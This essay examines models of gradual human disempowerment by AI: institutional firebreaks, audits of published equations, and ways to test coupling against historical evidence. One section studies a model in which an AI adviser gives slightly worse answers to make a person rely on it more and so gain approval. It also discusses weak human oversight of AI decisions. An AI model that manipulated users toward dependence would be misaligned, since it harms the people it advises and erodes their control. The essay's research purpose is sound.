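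How much harm the law does depends on whose political speech it restricts. The plaintiffs include the Montana Republican State Central Committee, which says it relies on corporate contributions to support candidates, and conservative nonprofits that say the law silences them. Their complaint is relevant to human leverage whatever the court decides, because people also organize through nonprofits. The law would apparently also stop an incorporated residents' group from spending money on a ballot campaign against a data center, though its members could still donate as individuals.

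### Proposals for AI

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* contains the most explicit plan for isolating institutions from one another. It proposes capital controls to limit the flow of money between domains, restrictions on corporate political speech, and self-governing cultural bodies free of economic and political pressure. It also proposes constitutional protection for the budgets of institutions that work on long-term prevention, so that only a supermajority could change them, and a requirement that people deliberate over the most important government decisions.

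In a model, the speech restrictions weaken the link from the economy to the state, self-governing cultural bodies are independent nodes, and the protected budgets are a reserve. Required deliberation adds delay, but the paper's main argument for it is that people lose the ability to deliberate if they never do it, so it also maintains a reserve of skill. The capital controls are harder to model because such controls normally restrict money that crosses a national border, and the paper doesn't explain which payments between, say, a company and a broadcaster they would stop.

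The plan's stated drawback is deliberate inefficiency. It includes no evidence from places that have tried these measures. In its simulations, safeguards such as registers for contesting decisions delayed the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35 years, but those figures don't cover the isolation measures.

Kulveit and colleagues propose regulation that requires human oversight of critical decisions and limits AI systems' autonomy, asset ownership and market participation. They would also tax AI revenue progressively to redistribute income and subsidize human participation in important sectors. The oversight rule could fail the way oversight did at the disability agency, where officials signed every decision but prevailed in only a tenth of contested cases. To act as a reserve, the rule would have to guarantee people enough time and knowledge to overrule the AI, which the subsidy could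 pay for. Redistribution reduces the first loss but shifts part of the burden to the state.

Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. Every limit reduces the economic value of AI, and the larger the reduction, the more companies gain by evading the limit. Countries that adopt strict limits may also fall behind those that don't. A modeler who represents a firebreak as a permanently weaker link will therefore probably overstate its effect, especially where AI is most profitable.

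### What a firebreak also blocks

Regulation, protest and press scrutiny travel along the same links as bought laws and propaganda, so a firebreak that weakens a link regardless of what the link carries will block both.

The entry of 0.5 for the economy's effect on the state could be the difference between two much larger effects. A loss of control over the economy weakens people's control over the state, for example because companies grow richer and buy influence. It also triggers repair, as when laid-off workers organize and vote. The table compares two countries with identical matrices. In both, a firebreak halves the harm but blocks all the repair.

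| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Harm through the link | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Repair through the link | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Net link, as the matrix shows it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total loss without the firebreak | 0.365 | 0.365 |
| Net link with the firebreak | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| Total loss with the firebreak | 0.303 | 0.414 |

The firebreak helps the first country and harms the second, and a modeler can't tell from the matrix alone which country is which. All the earlier calculations that halve a link assume that harm and repair shrink in proportion, so a modeler needs separate estimates of harm and repair before recommending a firebreak.

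Research on network repair shows the same tension. *Strategy for stopping failure cascades in interdependent networks* (La Rocca, Stanley and Braunstein, 2018) describes how to limit a cascade by reconnecting isolated groups of nodes to the main cluster before they fail. Valdez and colleagues describe another method, which restores a failed pair of nodes only if both have a working neighbor in the main cluster. In both models, a part that stays cut off can't recover. An isolated court may escape the pressure on the rest of the state, but if it goes wrong on its own, outsiders will find it harder to correct.

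Valdez and colleagues also offer a partial rule for telling the two kinds of link apart. If a broken control unit never causes a power station to fail, adding a control system can only make the grid more reliable, but the system becomes dangerous when stations can't run without it. The first case fits the Polish simulation in which coupling protected the grid.

For institutions, the equivalent is to imagine that people have lost all leverage over the sender, and to compare that with having no sender at all. A local newspaper that no longer investigates the council leaves residents roughly where they would be without a newspaper, so there is little to gain from cutting the link in advance. An AI supplier that an agency can't work without is worse than no supplier, because the agency has lost the staff it would otherwise have had. A broadcaster can fall on either side, since it may stop reporting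 or start spreading propaganda. This suggests the following rule:

1. If losing the sender would leave people no worse off than never having had it, keep the link.
2. If it would leave them worse off, look for separate channels within the link and block only the harmful ones.
3. If the channels can't be separated, weaken the link only if this would prevent more harm than the repair it blocks.
4. If nobody can estimate the harm and the repair, leave the link open and build a reserve at the receiving end.

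For the third step, a modeler could list the contested decisions that a link has influenced in the past ten years, and count how many moved toward what most people wanted and how many moved away. Past counts will be misleading if AI changes who uses the link, so someone has to repeat the count.

Montana's initiative partly follows the second step, because it exempts news and editorial content. Its treatment of nonprofits is less precise, since they can both channel a hidden donor's money and run ordinary citizens' campaigns. A law requiring nonprofits to name their large donors would target hidden money more narrowly, but it wouldn't affect companies that spend openly.

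The fourth step favors reserves because they don't block anyone's messages. An agency that can still decide claims without its software remains open to complaints, court orders and newspaper stories, and is better able to act on them.

### Who keeps the firebreak standing

Most of the firebreaks above rely on the state for enforcement, including those meant to protect people's leverage over the state. If that leverage shrinks, enforcement may weaken too. Suppose a firebreak halves the link from the economy to the state to 0.25, but the link rises as people lose leverage over the state and returns to 0.5 once they have lost a tenth of it. After an initial loss of 0.05 in the economy, the firebreak partly holds, and the total loss is 0.152, compared with 0.183 without it. After an initial loss of 0.10, the firebreak fails completely, and the total loss is 0.365, the same as without it.

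Montana already has a version of this problem. The lawsuit over the state's initiative names the attorney general as a defendant, but *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the group that campaigned for the initiative is now asking to defend it in court. If the court refuses such a request, a law can lose its defender without any vote to repeal it.

A firebreak is safer if whoever enforces it doesn't depend on the institution the firebreak protects. For example, citizens could have the right to sue over violations, and the body that checks an agency's reserve could have its own funding. Penalties that apply by default also help. Under Initiative 194, an organization that breaks the rules loses privileges such as limited liability, which shields its owners from its debts, although someone still has to prove the violation.

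*Policy myopia* proposes supermajority protection for prevention budgets. Giving firebreaks the same protection would make them harder to remove after people have lost influence. It would also make mistaken ones harder to correct, and the paper warns against locking in present values. This risk is greatest for rules that cut links, because they lock in today's judgment about which links are harmful. A protected budget for human skills carries less of that risk, but it has to start while skilled people, such as caseworkers who can decide a claim unaided, are still there to train their successors.

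## Checking what published AI models assume

The firebreak comparisons used invented numbers to show how a model behaves. A few published models give dates, such as the year after which people could no longer recover their influence. Before relying on such a date, a reader should check whether the equations allowed any other outcome. A result is built in if it follows from the form of the equations, whatever numbers the modeler chooses. A built-in result may still be true, but running the model provides no evidence for it.

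### A capacity that can only fall

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, which Subramanyam Sahoo published in March 2026, comes closest to a formal model of the whole hypothesis. Its main variable, C, is human decision-making capacity, meaning an institution's ability to contest and change what AI recommends. Each year's capacity depends on the year before:

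C(t+1) = C(t) · (1 − δD(t) − α·[unused])

D is the share of decisions that AI makes without human deliberation. The bracket equals 1 in a year when people don't use their capacity and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09, so an institution that delegates every decision and doesn't use its capacity loses 17 percent of it a year. In a second equation, delegation grows as capacity falls and as AI-run media amplify alarming events. Sahoo reports that capacity passes a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after 40 to 50 years with slower rates and 8 to 12 with faster ones.

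The factor that multiplies C(t) is never above 1, so capacity can never rise. If people stopped delegating altogether, they would keep what was left but regain nothing. Recovery is therefore impossible at any level of capacity, above the threshold as well as below it. Sahoo justifies the threshold on economic grounds, because rebuilding human expertise would have to compete for money with efficient AI. That may be right, but the equation includes no budget and no rebuilding, so it can't be used to test the idea.

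Other models of state capacity allow for rebuilding. *Statehood Without Capacity* (2026), which is about fragmented states, uses K(t+1) = (1 − δ)K(t) + I(t), where K is capacity, δ is the fraction lost each period, and I is new investment. The model still produces a trap because it assumes that fragmentation reduces investment, but readers can see that assumption and dispute it.

The next table shows how much the missing term matters. In each row, an institution loses 17 percent of its capacity a year for 20 years, and then the losses stop. The rebuilding rates are invented.

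| Rebuilding | Capacity after 20 years | Time to full recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in Sahoo's equation | 2% | Never |
| 5 points a year, whatever the current level | 31% | About 14 years |
| 5% of current capacity a year | 8% | About 52 years |

The last row applies to a skill that only skilled people can teach. Both kinds of rebuilding start at 5 points a year, but one takes nearly four times as long as the other.

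Sahoo also says the system has two possible outcomes, because institutions that start with high capacity can limit delegation. Under the printed equation, though, they would have to keep delegation at exactly zero to avoid losing capacity. If AI decided a tenth of all matters and people stayed in practice, capacity would still halve about every 86 years. One of the paper's charts shows capacity recovering under the full set of proposed reforms, but the printed equation can't produce that curve.

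The paper never gives the threshold a number, although the date depends on it. At a steady loss of 8 percent a year, capacity falls to half after about 8 years, to a fifth after 19 and to a tenth after 28. The date also depends on how much capacity there is at the start. The essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* accepts Sahoo's chain of decay but disputes the assumption that institutions are healthy when it begins, noting, for example, that the share of US adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19 percent in 2017 to 28 percent in 2023. If capacity starts at half, it reaches a fifth after 11 years instead of 19. A decline that began before AI also needs its own term in the equation, or the model will attribute all of it to AI.

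The paper's central claim about spread is that losses in the economy, politics and culture amplify one another, and its abstract says that simulations demonstrate this. But the equations have only one capacity variable, C, so they can't show a loss spreading from one institution to another. A test would need a separate C for each institution and a term that lowers the state's capacity when people lose capacity in the economy. The modeler could then set that term to zero and see how much of the loss remained.

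### Where the numbers come from

Sahoo bases the two rates on research into outsourcing, privatization and fading skills, but some of the conversions are wrong. The paper cites studies in which skills fade by 5 to 20 percent a month and converts this to 8 to 12 percent a year, but even 5 percent a month compounds to 46 percent a year. A few lines later, it equates 10 to 20 percent a month with 60 to 95 percent a year.

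At least two of the sources also look unsuitable, judging by their titles. One reference for monthly skill loss is called "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory". The reference for capability lost when people change roles is an essay on superintelligence and corporate capitalism. These references don't establish the rates of 0.08 and 0.09, which could be too high or too low.

For its historical check, the paper uses the US federal budget. It reports that spending on prevention, such as preparedness and long-term planning, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 in constant dollars, and from about 86 to about 52 percent of all federal spending. These figures can't all be right. If $150 billion were 86 percent of the total, the government would have spent about $174 billion in 2007. It spent about $2.7 trillion, so the share would be closer to 5 percent. The 2024 figures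 imply a similar total, about $177 billion, so the percentages may refer to some small part of the budget that the paper doesn't identify.

Even with correct shares, the case would test only whether prevention budgets recover after a crisis. Officials handing decisions to advanced AI could explain hardly any of the decline. The reported fall works out to 2.8 percent a year. If spending were a fair measure of capacity, that would fit the slowest of the three scenarios better than the baseline.

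### Four curves through the same data

Sahoo concludes that the threshold is robust because it appears in all three scenarios. But the scenarios differ only in δ and α. Capacity can't rise for any positive values of these parameters, so varying them can't show whether the decline is irreversible.

A model of human skill from the same month shows what changing the form can do. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, let skill H and delegation D affect each other:

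dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

In the first equation, people learn through the tasks they still do themselves, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. They forget in proportion to what they delegate. Setting ε to 0.01 lets them relearn even when they have almost no skill left. In the second equation, delegation grows when AI's capability exceeds people's, and when others delegate.

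Park and colleagues fitted this equation and three simpler curves to average mathematics scores from seven rounds of PISA, an international school test, between 2003 and 2022. All four fit fairly well, explaining between 82 and 92 percent of the variation. If the technology disappeared, skill would eventually return under the three simpler curves, but under the new equation it would stay near zero for a very long time once it had fallen far enough. These predictions can't be tested against the scores, because no country in the data took the technology away. The scores also cover the spread of the internet rather than AI, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't establish a cause.

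In the study's best-known result, skill collapses once AI reaches a threshold of about 85 percent of expert performance. This threshold comes from simulations of 100 people with random variation. In the equations without randomness, people who are fully skilled and delegate nothing stay that way as long as AI remains below expert level. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis because the evidence supports their forgetting rates but not a sudden collapse.

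The study is less careful about recovery, claiming that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. If we read the rates fitted to the test scores as yearly rates, people would lose only 4 percent of their skill over ten years of complete delegation. Starting from the 2003 average, they would need about eight years of practice to regain it. Losing nine tenths of the skill would take nearly 600 years. Forgetting is much faster in some of the study's other examples, such as 2 percent a week among doctors who used AI to examine the colon, but the study gives no relearning rates for those examples. A modeler needs the forgetting and relearning rates from the same setting.

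With those precautions, this equation could represent the staff of one institution in a larger model, because it allows recovery and lets delegation respond to skill. It also gives a way to study reserves. In the simulations with AI at 90 percent of expert level, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks unaided raised their final skill from 0.16 to 0.31, where 1 is full skill.

### A threshold that the equations don't contain

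Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, add the quality of shared knowledge. Their May 2026 model follows human cognition H, data quality Q and AI capability M:

dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH + r_H

dQ/dt = cH − dA + r_Q

dM/dt = eQ − fS + r_M

Here u is how much people rely on AI for thinking. A is AI-made content and S is its share of the training data, and both grow in proportion to u times M. The r terms are outside help, such as education or careful selection of data. The idea is that people who think less write poorer material, and AI trained on it gets worse.

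The paper's diagram shows human cognition and AI capability affecting each other. But AI capability (M) doesn't appear in the first equation, so it has no effect on human cognition. It doesn't affect reliance (u) either, because the modeler sets u from outside the model.

Wu and colleagues derive three regimes, in which the three quantities grow together, settle in a fragile balance or degenerate. They also report a critical level of reliance at which the healthy state loses its stability. That doesn't follow from the printed equations. For any fixed u above zero, these are linear and have exactly one resting point, which is always stable. If a and b are 1 and there is no outside help, human cognition settles at (1 − u)/u:

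| Reliance on AI (u) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cognition at rest (H) | 4 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

The decline is smooth and steepest at low reliance. If reliance falls from 0.8 to 0.2, cognition returns to 4. So the model predicts harm from AI use, but no tipping point or permanent loss. Wu and colleagues describe the model as conceptual and don't claim to have validated it.

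The equation for Q could still help represent culture, where one concern is that people learn from AI-generated material. The modeler would first have to complete the feedback loop by making reliance depend on AI's capability and people's skill.

### One person and an AI adviser

The most careful derivation covers the smallest system. In August 2026, Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, modeled one person who takes advice from an AI that can only talk. Reliance, ε, is the share of the person's behavior that follows the advice:

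ε(t+1) = (1 − δ)ε(t) + η(1 − ε(t))

A fraction δ of reliance fades each round, and η measures how strongly the AI's message builds it. If η is constant, reliance settles at η/(η + δ), so when η equals δ, the person ends up following half the advice.

The AI earns approval, and people who rely on it more are assumed to approve more. Each round it can give its best answer or a slightly less useful one that builds reliance. In Oberman's example, building reliance lowers approval by 0.1 now and at first adds 0.01 in every later round, with each round counting 5 percent less than the one before. The later gains total about 0.097 in a session of 15 rounds, so the AI's best strategy is to give its best answer every time. With 16 rounds they total 0.102, which is enough to make building reliance the better strategy.

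The model can also be used to test safeguards. A safety check at launch can't guarantee a limit on the loss, because the conversation changes the person's reliance after the check. A permanent cap on reliance limits how much control the person can lose from then on, but it does not undo earlier bad decisions. Erasing the AI's memory often enough removes its incentive to make the person more reliant on it.

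The 15-round result assumes no recovery, meaning that reliance doesn't fade during a session. By Oberman's formula, if reliance faded by more than about 4.7 percent a round, the AI in this example would never gain by cultivating it, however long the session. To apply the result to a real product, a modeler would therefore have to measure how quickly people go back to making their own decisions.

This equation could describe how far an official follows software, with ε near 0.9 on contested claims at the disability agency. It can't by itself show how loss of control spreads between institutions. Oberman calls the guarantees "per-relationship, not systemic" and notes that the people who enforce an institution's cap may also rely on AI. The larger model would add that dependence as a coupling. The equation also leaves out fading skill, which one like Park's could represent.

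### A simulation of political reaction

A simulation posted on a discussion forum in March 2026 does link the economy to politics. AI companies gain power as their technology improves and replaces workers. Unemployment makes the public aware of the problem after about a year and a half, and awareness turns into policy about two and a half years later. Meanwhile the companies' growing power raises "capture", the extent to which they have weakened the laws in practice. The rule for how strongly society pushes back is

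reaction = policy × (1 − capture)

If policy strength is 0.8 and capture is 0.9, the reaction is 0.08. Strong laws can therefore have almost no practical effect, which an index of laws passed would not show.

In the base case, the window for intervention closes around 2027. AI companies reach 60 percent of power, the simulation's crisis point, in about 2031 if automation is fast, and in 2038 or 2041 in two slower scenarios. The author concedes that the 60 percent threshold is a choice, that the timing could be off by three to five years, and that the model ignores energy limits and largely treats rival companies as one group. The delays alone largely explain the 2027 date, because a response that takes four years must start by then to arrive by 2031.

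The post says the net reaction can turn negative, but under this rule that can happen only if capture exceeds 1. Laws can do net harm, for instance by protecting large AI companies from smaller rivals, but the model would need a separate term to represent that.

The larger problem is that the simulation measures capture by the growth of lobbying budgets, which shows what companies spend but not what they get for it. In the 2026 midterms, heavy spending coincided with a backlash against data centers. The author admits that the model may give too little weight to such resistance. If the model included public opposition that grew with capture and limited it, it could give a different date or none.

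### Other models with more than one moving part

Some newer models link two or more parts of society, but a link in the equations may have very little effect. In *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026), controversy about government AI lowers public trust in it, and trust affects later controversy. The paper clearly lists its assumptions, including that the strength of every link stays constant, and derives the spectral radius that determines whether a disturbance dies out.

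In their main example the radius is 0.8999. If trust had no effect on controversy, it would be 0.9, because controversy alone keeps nine tenths of its strength from one step to the next. Making that effect ten times stronger moves the stability limit by less than 0.001. The two-way link therefore barely affects stability here, which depends on how long people remember controversies and how far one sets off another. Lai and colleagues haven't calibrated the model, and they say it describes recovery from a shock, not an irreversible change of regime.

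Models of politics can also reach opposite conclusions because they start from different assumptions about revolt. In *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), an elite shares just enough wealth to keep people from rebelling. Revolution never happens, but redistribution continues because a revolt could succeed. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) describes a model in which automation and repression are complements, so more of one makes the other more worthwhile. If AI also made revolt hopeless, the elite in the first model would have no reason to share, and that model would forecast lasting neglect instead of lasting redistribution, even if the rest of it stayed the same.

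*Polarization by Design* (2025) links public opinion to politics and finds that cheaper AI persuasion encourages a single elite to divide the public, because a divided public is easier to move when the elite's plans change. With two rival elites, the incentive can reverse, since a divided public is also easier for an opponent to win over. A model that treats "elites" as one actor would rule out this reversal. *Fragility and regime stability in a state–society dynamic model* (Colonescu, 2026) models state and society as developing together and shows that random shocks can push a balanced system toward either despotism or the collapse of the state. A model in which human leverage can only decline would not distinguish between those two outcomes.

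Adding more variables doesn't solve the problem. *A Delayed Generalized Lotka–Volterra Model for Threshold Instability and Structural Recognition* (2026) connects five variables, including resilience and legitimacy, and allows for delays in their effects. The paper states that the signs of the links encode its assumptions. For example, the model assumes that complexity always weakens resilience, so simulations of it can't provide evidence for that claim.

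*Civilizational Metamaterials* (2026) reports a built-in result well. It models errors that spread as AI systems delegate tasks to one another. In the simplest case, if each decision triggers β more, checks must catch at least 1 − 1/β of the errors to keep them from multiplying. That is half if β is 2 and 90 percent if β is 10. The paper states that this threshold comes from a standard class of models and is not a new prediction.

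### An audit list

A reader can run most of these checks with the printed equations and a spreadsheet:

1. Start the model in a damaged state and remove the pressure from AI. If nothing can improve, the modeler has assumed that the loss is permanent.
2. Find the term that carries a loss from one institution to another, set it to zero and run the model again. The difference is the amount of spread that the model shows.
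3. Trace each parameter to its source, and check that the source measured the same thing over the same unit of time. Mark every value that someone chose by judgment.
4. Find the value of each threshold and move it. If the date moves just as much, report a range of dates.
5. Try another equation that fits the same data, such as one with a different kind of rebuilding, as well as other numbers. Keep only the conclusions that survive both changes.
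6. Check that the equations can produce the published charts, and that no share or probability leaves the range from 0 to 1.

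## Testing a model against social evidence

A model can pass all of these checks and still be wrong about real societies, so a modeler also has to compare it with past events. Brummitt and colleagues tried this with their chain of linked tipping points, using the Arab Spring, the protests that began in Tunisia in December 2010 and soon appeared across the Middle East and North Africa.

### The Arab Spring test

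In this test, each country is a system that can tip from quiet to protest. The model requires values for how close each country was to tipping and how strongly other countries influenced it. Nobody can measure either directly, so the researchers used unemployment in 2010 as a sign of closeness to tipping. For influence, they used a Facebook list of the five foreign countries where each country's users had the most friends.

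The main graph covers 16 countries that had protests. Protests tended to start earlier in countries with higher unemployment, by about 3.2 days for each extra percentage point. Unemployment accounts for a quarter of the variation in start dates (R² = 0.25). If unemployment had nothing to do with timing, chance alone would produce a trend at least this strong about 6 times in 100 (p = 0.06). Internet use, food prices and political freedoms were all worse predictors.

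Even the result for unemployment is fragile, because it was the best of many attributes that the researchers tried. Testing ten unrelated attributes gives about a 46 percent chance that at least one reaches a p-value of 0.06. The graph also leaves out Mauritania, whose unemployment rate of 31 percent would have squeezed the other countries together. At 3.2 days per percentage point, Mauritania's protests should have started about two months before those in a country with 12 percent unemployment, but they began ten weeks after Tunisia's.

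To look for local spread, the researchers counted how many of the 20 countries with protests had a neighbor whose protests began earlier. The count was 11, which is more than random start dates would usually produce (p = 0.02). With Facebook links in place of neighbors, the count was 14, but random start dates would produce a count that high more often (p = 0.16).

They then searched for hops, in which a country seems to pass on influence without tipping first. For example, Saudis had more Facebook friends in Egypt than in any other foreign country, and Bahrainis had the most in Saudi Arabia. Protests began in Egypt on January 25, 2011, in Bahrain on February 14 and in Saudi Arabia only on March 15. They found ten such patterns, more than they found in 93.3 percent of versions with randomized dates.

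Brummitt and colleagues call this evidence circumstantial because a direct link from the first country to the third would explain a hop just as well. The lists stop at five countries, so they miss weaker links. Telephone records revealed one between Jordan and Oman, where people spent 8.3 million minutes on calls to each other in 2010, and that eliminated two of the ten patterns. Most of the ten also end in Bahrain, so they amount to far fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence. The Facebook lists date from 2012, so some of the friendships may have resulted from the protests.

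Another weakness is the comparison with random dates. Friendly countries might protest at about the same time because they influence each other, but also for other reasons, such as the similar economies, governments and grievances they may have. Shuffling the dates removes the effects of all these causes, so the comparison can't show whether the pattern came from influence or similarity.

### When linked institutions are also alike

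Shalizi and Thomas (2010) proved in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that this problem is general. Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties. If the similarity is in an unmeasured trait that also affects behavior, data on ties and behavior can't separate influence from homophily without strong further assumptions.

Two invented agencies show how the proof works. Both have directors who care mainly about cutting costs, which is why they hired the same consultant and got to know each other. The first agency replaces its caseworkers in spring and the second in autumn, and neither pays any attention to what the other does. A researcher who can't see the directors' priorities can still predict the second agency's decision from the first one's:

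1. The first agency's decision suggests that its director cares about costs.
2. The tie between the agencies suggests that the second director is similar.
3. A director who cares about costs is likely to replace caseworkers.

Controlling for the second agency's past doesn't solve this, because that past only partly reveals its director's priorities. The researcher would have to measure the priorities themselves, or at least those that led to the tie or the decision.

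The direction of friendship ties can suggest influence where there is none. Some researchers had hoped to use it to detect influence, reasoning that if one person names another as a friend and isn't named in return, influence should run mostly toward the person who did the naming. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 5,000 networks of 400 people who had no influence on one another, and the expected asymmetry still appeared in about 77 percent of the networks.

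Linked people and institutions also tend to share surroundings, which can be a common cause of similar outcomes. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (Ogburn, 2017) discusses the partial remedy of comparing only those within the same community. This works if researchers know the relevant boundaries, but they often don't.

AI makes both problems worse. It reaches most institutions within a few years of one another, so few remain unexposed for comparison. The reasons for adopting it, such as a tight budget or a particular supplier, may also be why two institutions are linked. AI also keeps changing, so correcting for permanent differences between institutions wouldn't account for the effect of a new model that made replacing staff attractive to both in the same year. A survey taken at a single moment is even weaker evidence. According to *Causal Inference Under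 Network Interference* (2025), it can't distinguish influence in either direction from a hidden cause of both outcomes.

### Evidence that can separate them

Staggered adoption helps separate spread from common pressure if the timing has nothing to do with politics. Suppose factories in one region automate in 2027 and factories in another in 2031, only because their equipment leases end in different years. Public offices in both regions use the same software throughout. By 2030, the share of contested government decisions that go the way most residents want has fallen from 60 to 48 percent in the first region and from 60 to 55 percent in the second. The second region's five-point fall is an estimate of the common pressure, and the first region's additional seven-point fall is evidence of spread from the economy. If residents of the first region lost 28 points more leverage over their employers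 than residents of the second, the coupling strength is 7/28, or 0.25.

This comparison can miss spread through national politics. If the laid-off workers lose influence over parliament, its laws affect both regions, so the seven-point estimate is too low. Comparing whole countries would include that route, but countries adopt AI at different speeds partly because their institutions differ, and those institutions also affect how the government responds.

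Links that break for unrelated reasons provide another kind of evidence. *Information Networks and Collective Action* (García-Jimeno, Iglesias and Yildirim, 2022) studies the Temperance Crusade of 1873 and 1874, in which almost 150,000 American women joined protests against saloons and liquor stores across 29 states. News of the protests traveled by railroad and telegraph. Railroad accidents could interrupt it, and they had nothing to do with how ready women in the next town were to protest, so the paper uses them to separate the influence of one town on another from conditions the towns shared. During the fastest phase, one more protest in neighboring towns linked by rail made a town about six times as likely to have its own protest in the following ten days.

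To test a model of human leverage, a modeler could look for towns whose only newspaper closed because its printing plant burned down. If newspapers transmit the loss or repair of human control between the economy and the council, later layoffs should affect residents' influence differently in those towns than in towns that kept their paper.

Natural experiments can also show that a plausible link had no detectable effect. Hills and distance kept West German television out of parts of East Germany, and many people believed that the broadcasts had helped start the protests of 1989. Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015) describes a study of 2,734 protest events that found no evidence of this. In *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes*, Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff compared towns with stronger and weaker signals from an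 American radio station in Berlin during the uprising of June 1953. They found no sign that the radio spread the protests either, and suggested that social ties did. Yet local newspapers were a key channel for spreading the Temperance Crusade. A modeler therefore can't assume that the link from media to protest is as strong in one setting as in another.

If no such accident of history is available, a placebo link may help. This is a pair of units that are as alike as a linked pair but can't influence each other. Shalizi and Thomas describe a study of widowhood in which Elwert and Christakis used ex-wives this way. Any association between a man's death and his ex-wife's measures similarity, and any additional association with his current wife's death probably measures influence. Two agencies that shared an office until ten years ago could serve the same purpose.

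The modeler can also calculate how much hidden similarity it would take to explain a result without any influence. Clark (2026), in *Sensitivity Bounds and Conservative Inference for Contagion under Latent Homophily*, divides the observed association by the largest one that a given degree of hidden similarity could create. Suppose agencies linked to an automated agency are 1.5 times as likely to automate the following year as agencies linked to a non-automated one. If hidden similarity could produce a ratio of at most 1.2, influence accounts for a ratio of at least 1.25 (1.5 / 1.2). If hidden similarity could produce a ratio of 1.6, it could account for the whole association, and there may be no influence.

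Clark applied this to the US bank bailout of 2008, which the House of Representatives rejected on September 29 and passed in amended form four days later, after 58 members switched from no to yes. The apparent influence between connected members remained when the analysis allowed for mild hidden similarity between them, but not when it allowed for a moderate amount. Given this modest result from four days of recorded votes, data on several decades of AI adoption are unlikely to give a clearer one without some outside interruption.

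### How societies differ from power grids

People react to forecasts. Jedlička gives the example of Karl Marx, who predicted conflict between workers and capitalists. Movements that adopted his theory tried to bring about what it predicted, while their opponents organized to prevent it. Similarly, a forecast that people will lose control of the state by 2040 might prompt a parliament to act, and the forecast's failure would then be weak evidence against the model. Modelers can partly avoid this problem by stating in advance what they expect under each policy and by testing the model on past cases in which nobody had seen the forecast.

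Institutions also change their links. García-Jimeno and colleagues could treat the railroad and telegraph networks as fixed because the crusade lasted less than a year. But the protests led to the founding of the Woman's Christian Temperance Union in 1874, which gave activists in different towns a permanent connection. Over several decades of AI adoption, unions, parties and suppliers will have far more time to create and cut links, so a map of couplings needs to record when each one existed.

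Some of those changes are deliberate attempts to stop the spread or to use it. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent troops to Bahrain in 2011 to help put down protests. According to Leon Trotsky, the Petrograd soviet seized the telegraph offices, railroad stations and printing plants during the Russian Revolution, so that nobody could send a telegram or print an appeal without its permission. A modeler who saw no protests in a neighboring country might conclude that the coupling was weak, when a government had feared it was strong and blocked the spread.

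The number of cases is small, and linked cases partly repeat the same information, so they count as even fewer independent observations. If every pair among 20 countries has a correlation of 0.3, Ogburn's formula for the effective sample size gives 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.3), or about three. An average over those 20 countries would be only as precise as one over three unrelated countries. Ordinary statistical tests don't account for this, so their results look too certain.

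Finally, different models can fit the same history. Suppose people lose 20 points of leverage over the economy and 10 over the state. One modeler explains this with a coupling of 0.5 and no direct pressure on the state, and another with direct pressure worth 10 points and no coupling. Both models fit perfectly, but a firebreak that halves the coupling would prevent five points of loss in the first and none in the second. *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026) describes a similar limit for new words. A single curve of how often a word appears can't separate how easily the word spreads from person to person from how many people use it and how often. More years of the same curve won't separate these either, but data on who talked to whom might, if it also covered an outside interruption.

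### Jedlička's critique and what a defender can answer

Jedlička's August 2026 critique centers on several of these difficulties. He argues that gradual scenarios treat technology as if it developed by its own logic, without society influencing it. He wants modelers to specify social mechanisms, meaning recurring processes through which people and institutions change how a technology spreads and what it does. Examples include resistance by workers and path dependence, in which an early choice becomes hard to reverse, as when the British Parliament settled a dispute over railway track widths in 1846.

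Other mechanisms could push people in opposite directions. Some may grow attached to AI companions and defend them, while others may feel that AI threatens their freedom and turn against it. Jedlička imagines these groups becoming entrenched political blocs. He calls the most extreme outcome a "social singularity", in which the expectation of very advanced AI disrupts society enough to change the technology's direction before it arrives. He therefore expects many branching futures rather than one smooth decline.

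A defender of the model can drop the smooth decline and keep the couplings, because it can include resistance as a negative coupling. The disagreement then depends on how strong that coupling is, which the critique doesn't estimate.

Some of Jedlička's own mechanisms also support the hypothesis. He describes a bloc of companies, workers and service firms whose livelihoods depend on AI and who use their money and votes to protect it. In this way, economic change can reduce other people's influence over the state. Path dependence would make that loss harder to reverse.

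His concessions also help the defender. He accepts that suppressing an uprising may strengthen the existing order for decades, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them. He also says his framework is not a complete predictive model. It allows decline, revolt, and revolt followed by further decline, so almost any history would be consistent with it.

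The defender also has no measurements showing that security forces equipped with AI would contain a revolt. Both sides could commit to predictions before looking at the data, for example about how much political influence people regained within ten years of losing a major local industry.

### A test protocol

No past case involves advanced AI, but some involve a similar first loss. Governments with large oil revenues stopped needing most of their citizens' taxes, and people in regions that lost their industry had less power to withhold work. The following test uses one group to predict the other:

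1. Before looking at outcomes, publish the definitions, the list of cases and a map of the links. Give every link a sign and a longest acceptable delay, and include resistance.
2. Choose cases in which the first loss had an outside cause, such as the discovery of an oil field or a mine that ran out. The people who score political influence should not know which places suffered the loss.
3. Estimate the link strengths from some of the resource-rich states, and then leave them alone.
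4. Predict what happened in the remaining resource-rich states, and after that in the regions that lost industry.
5. Make the same predictions with a rival model that has no coupling but includes the same outside pressures, such as recessions and national laws, and the same known similarities between places.
6. Repeat the test with the two groups swapped, and run it on placebo links, where it should find nothing.

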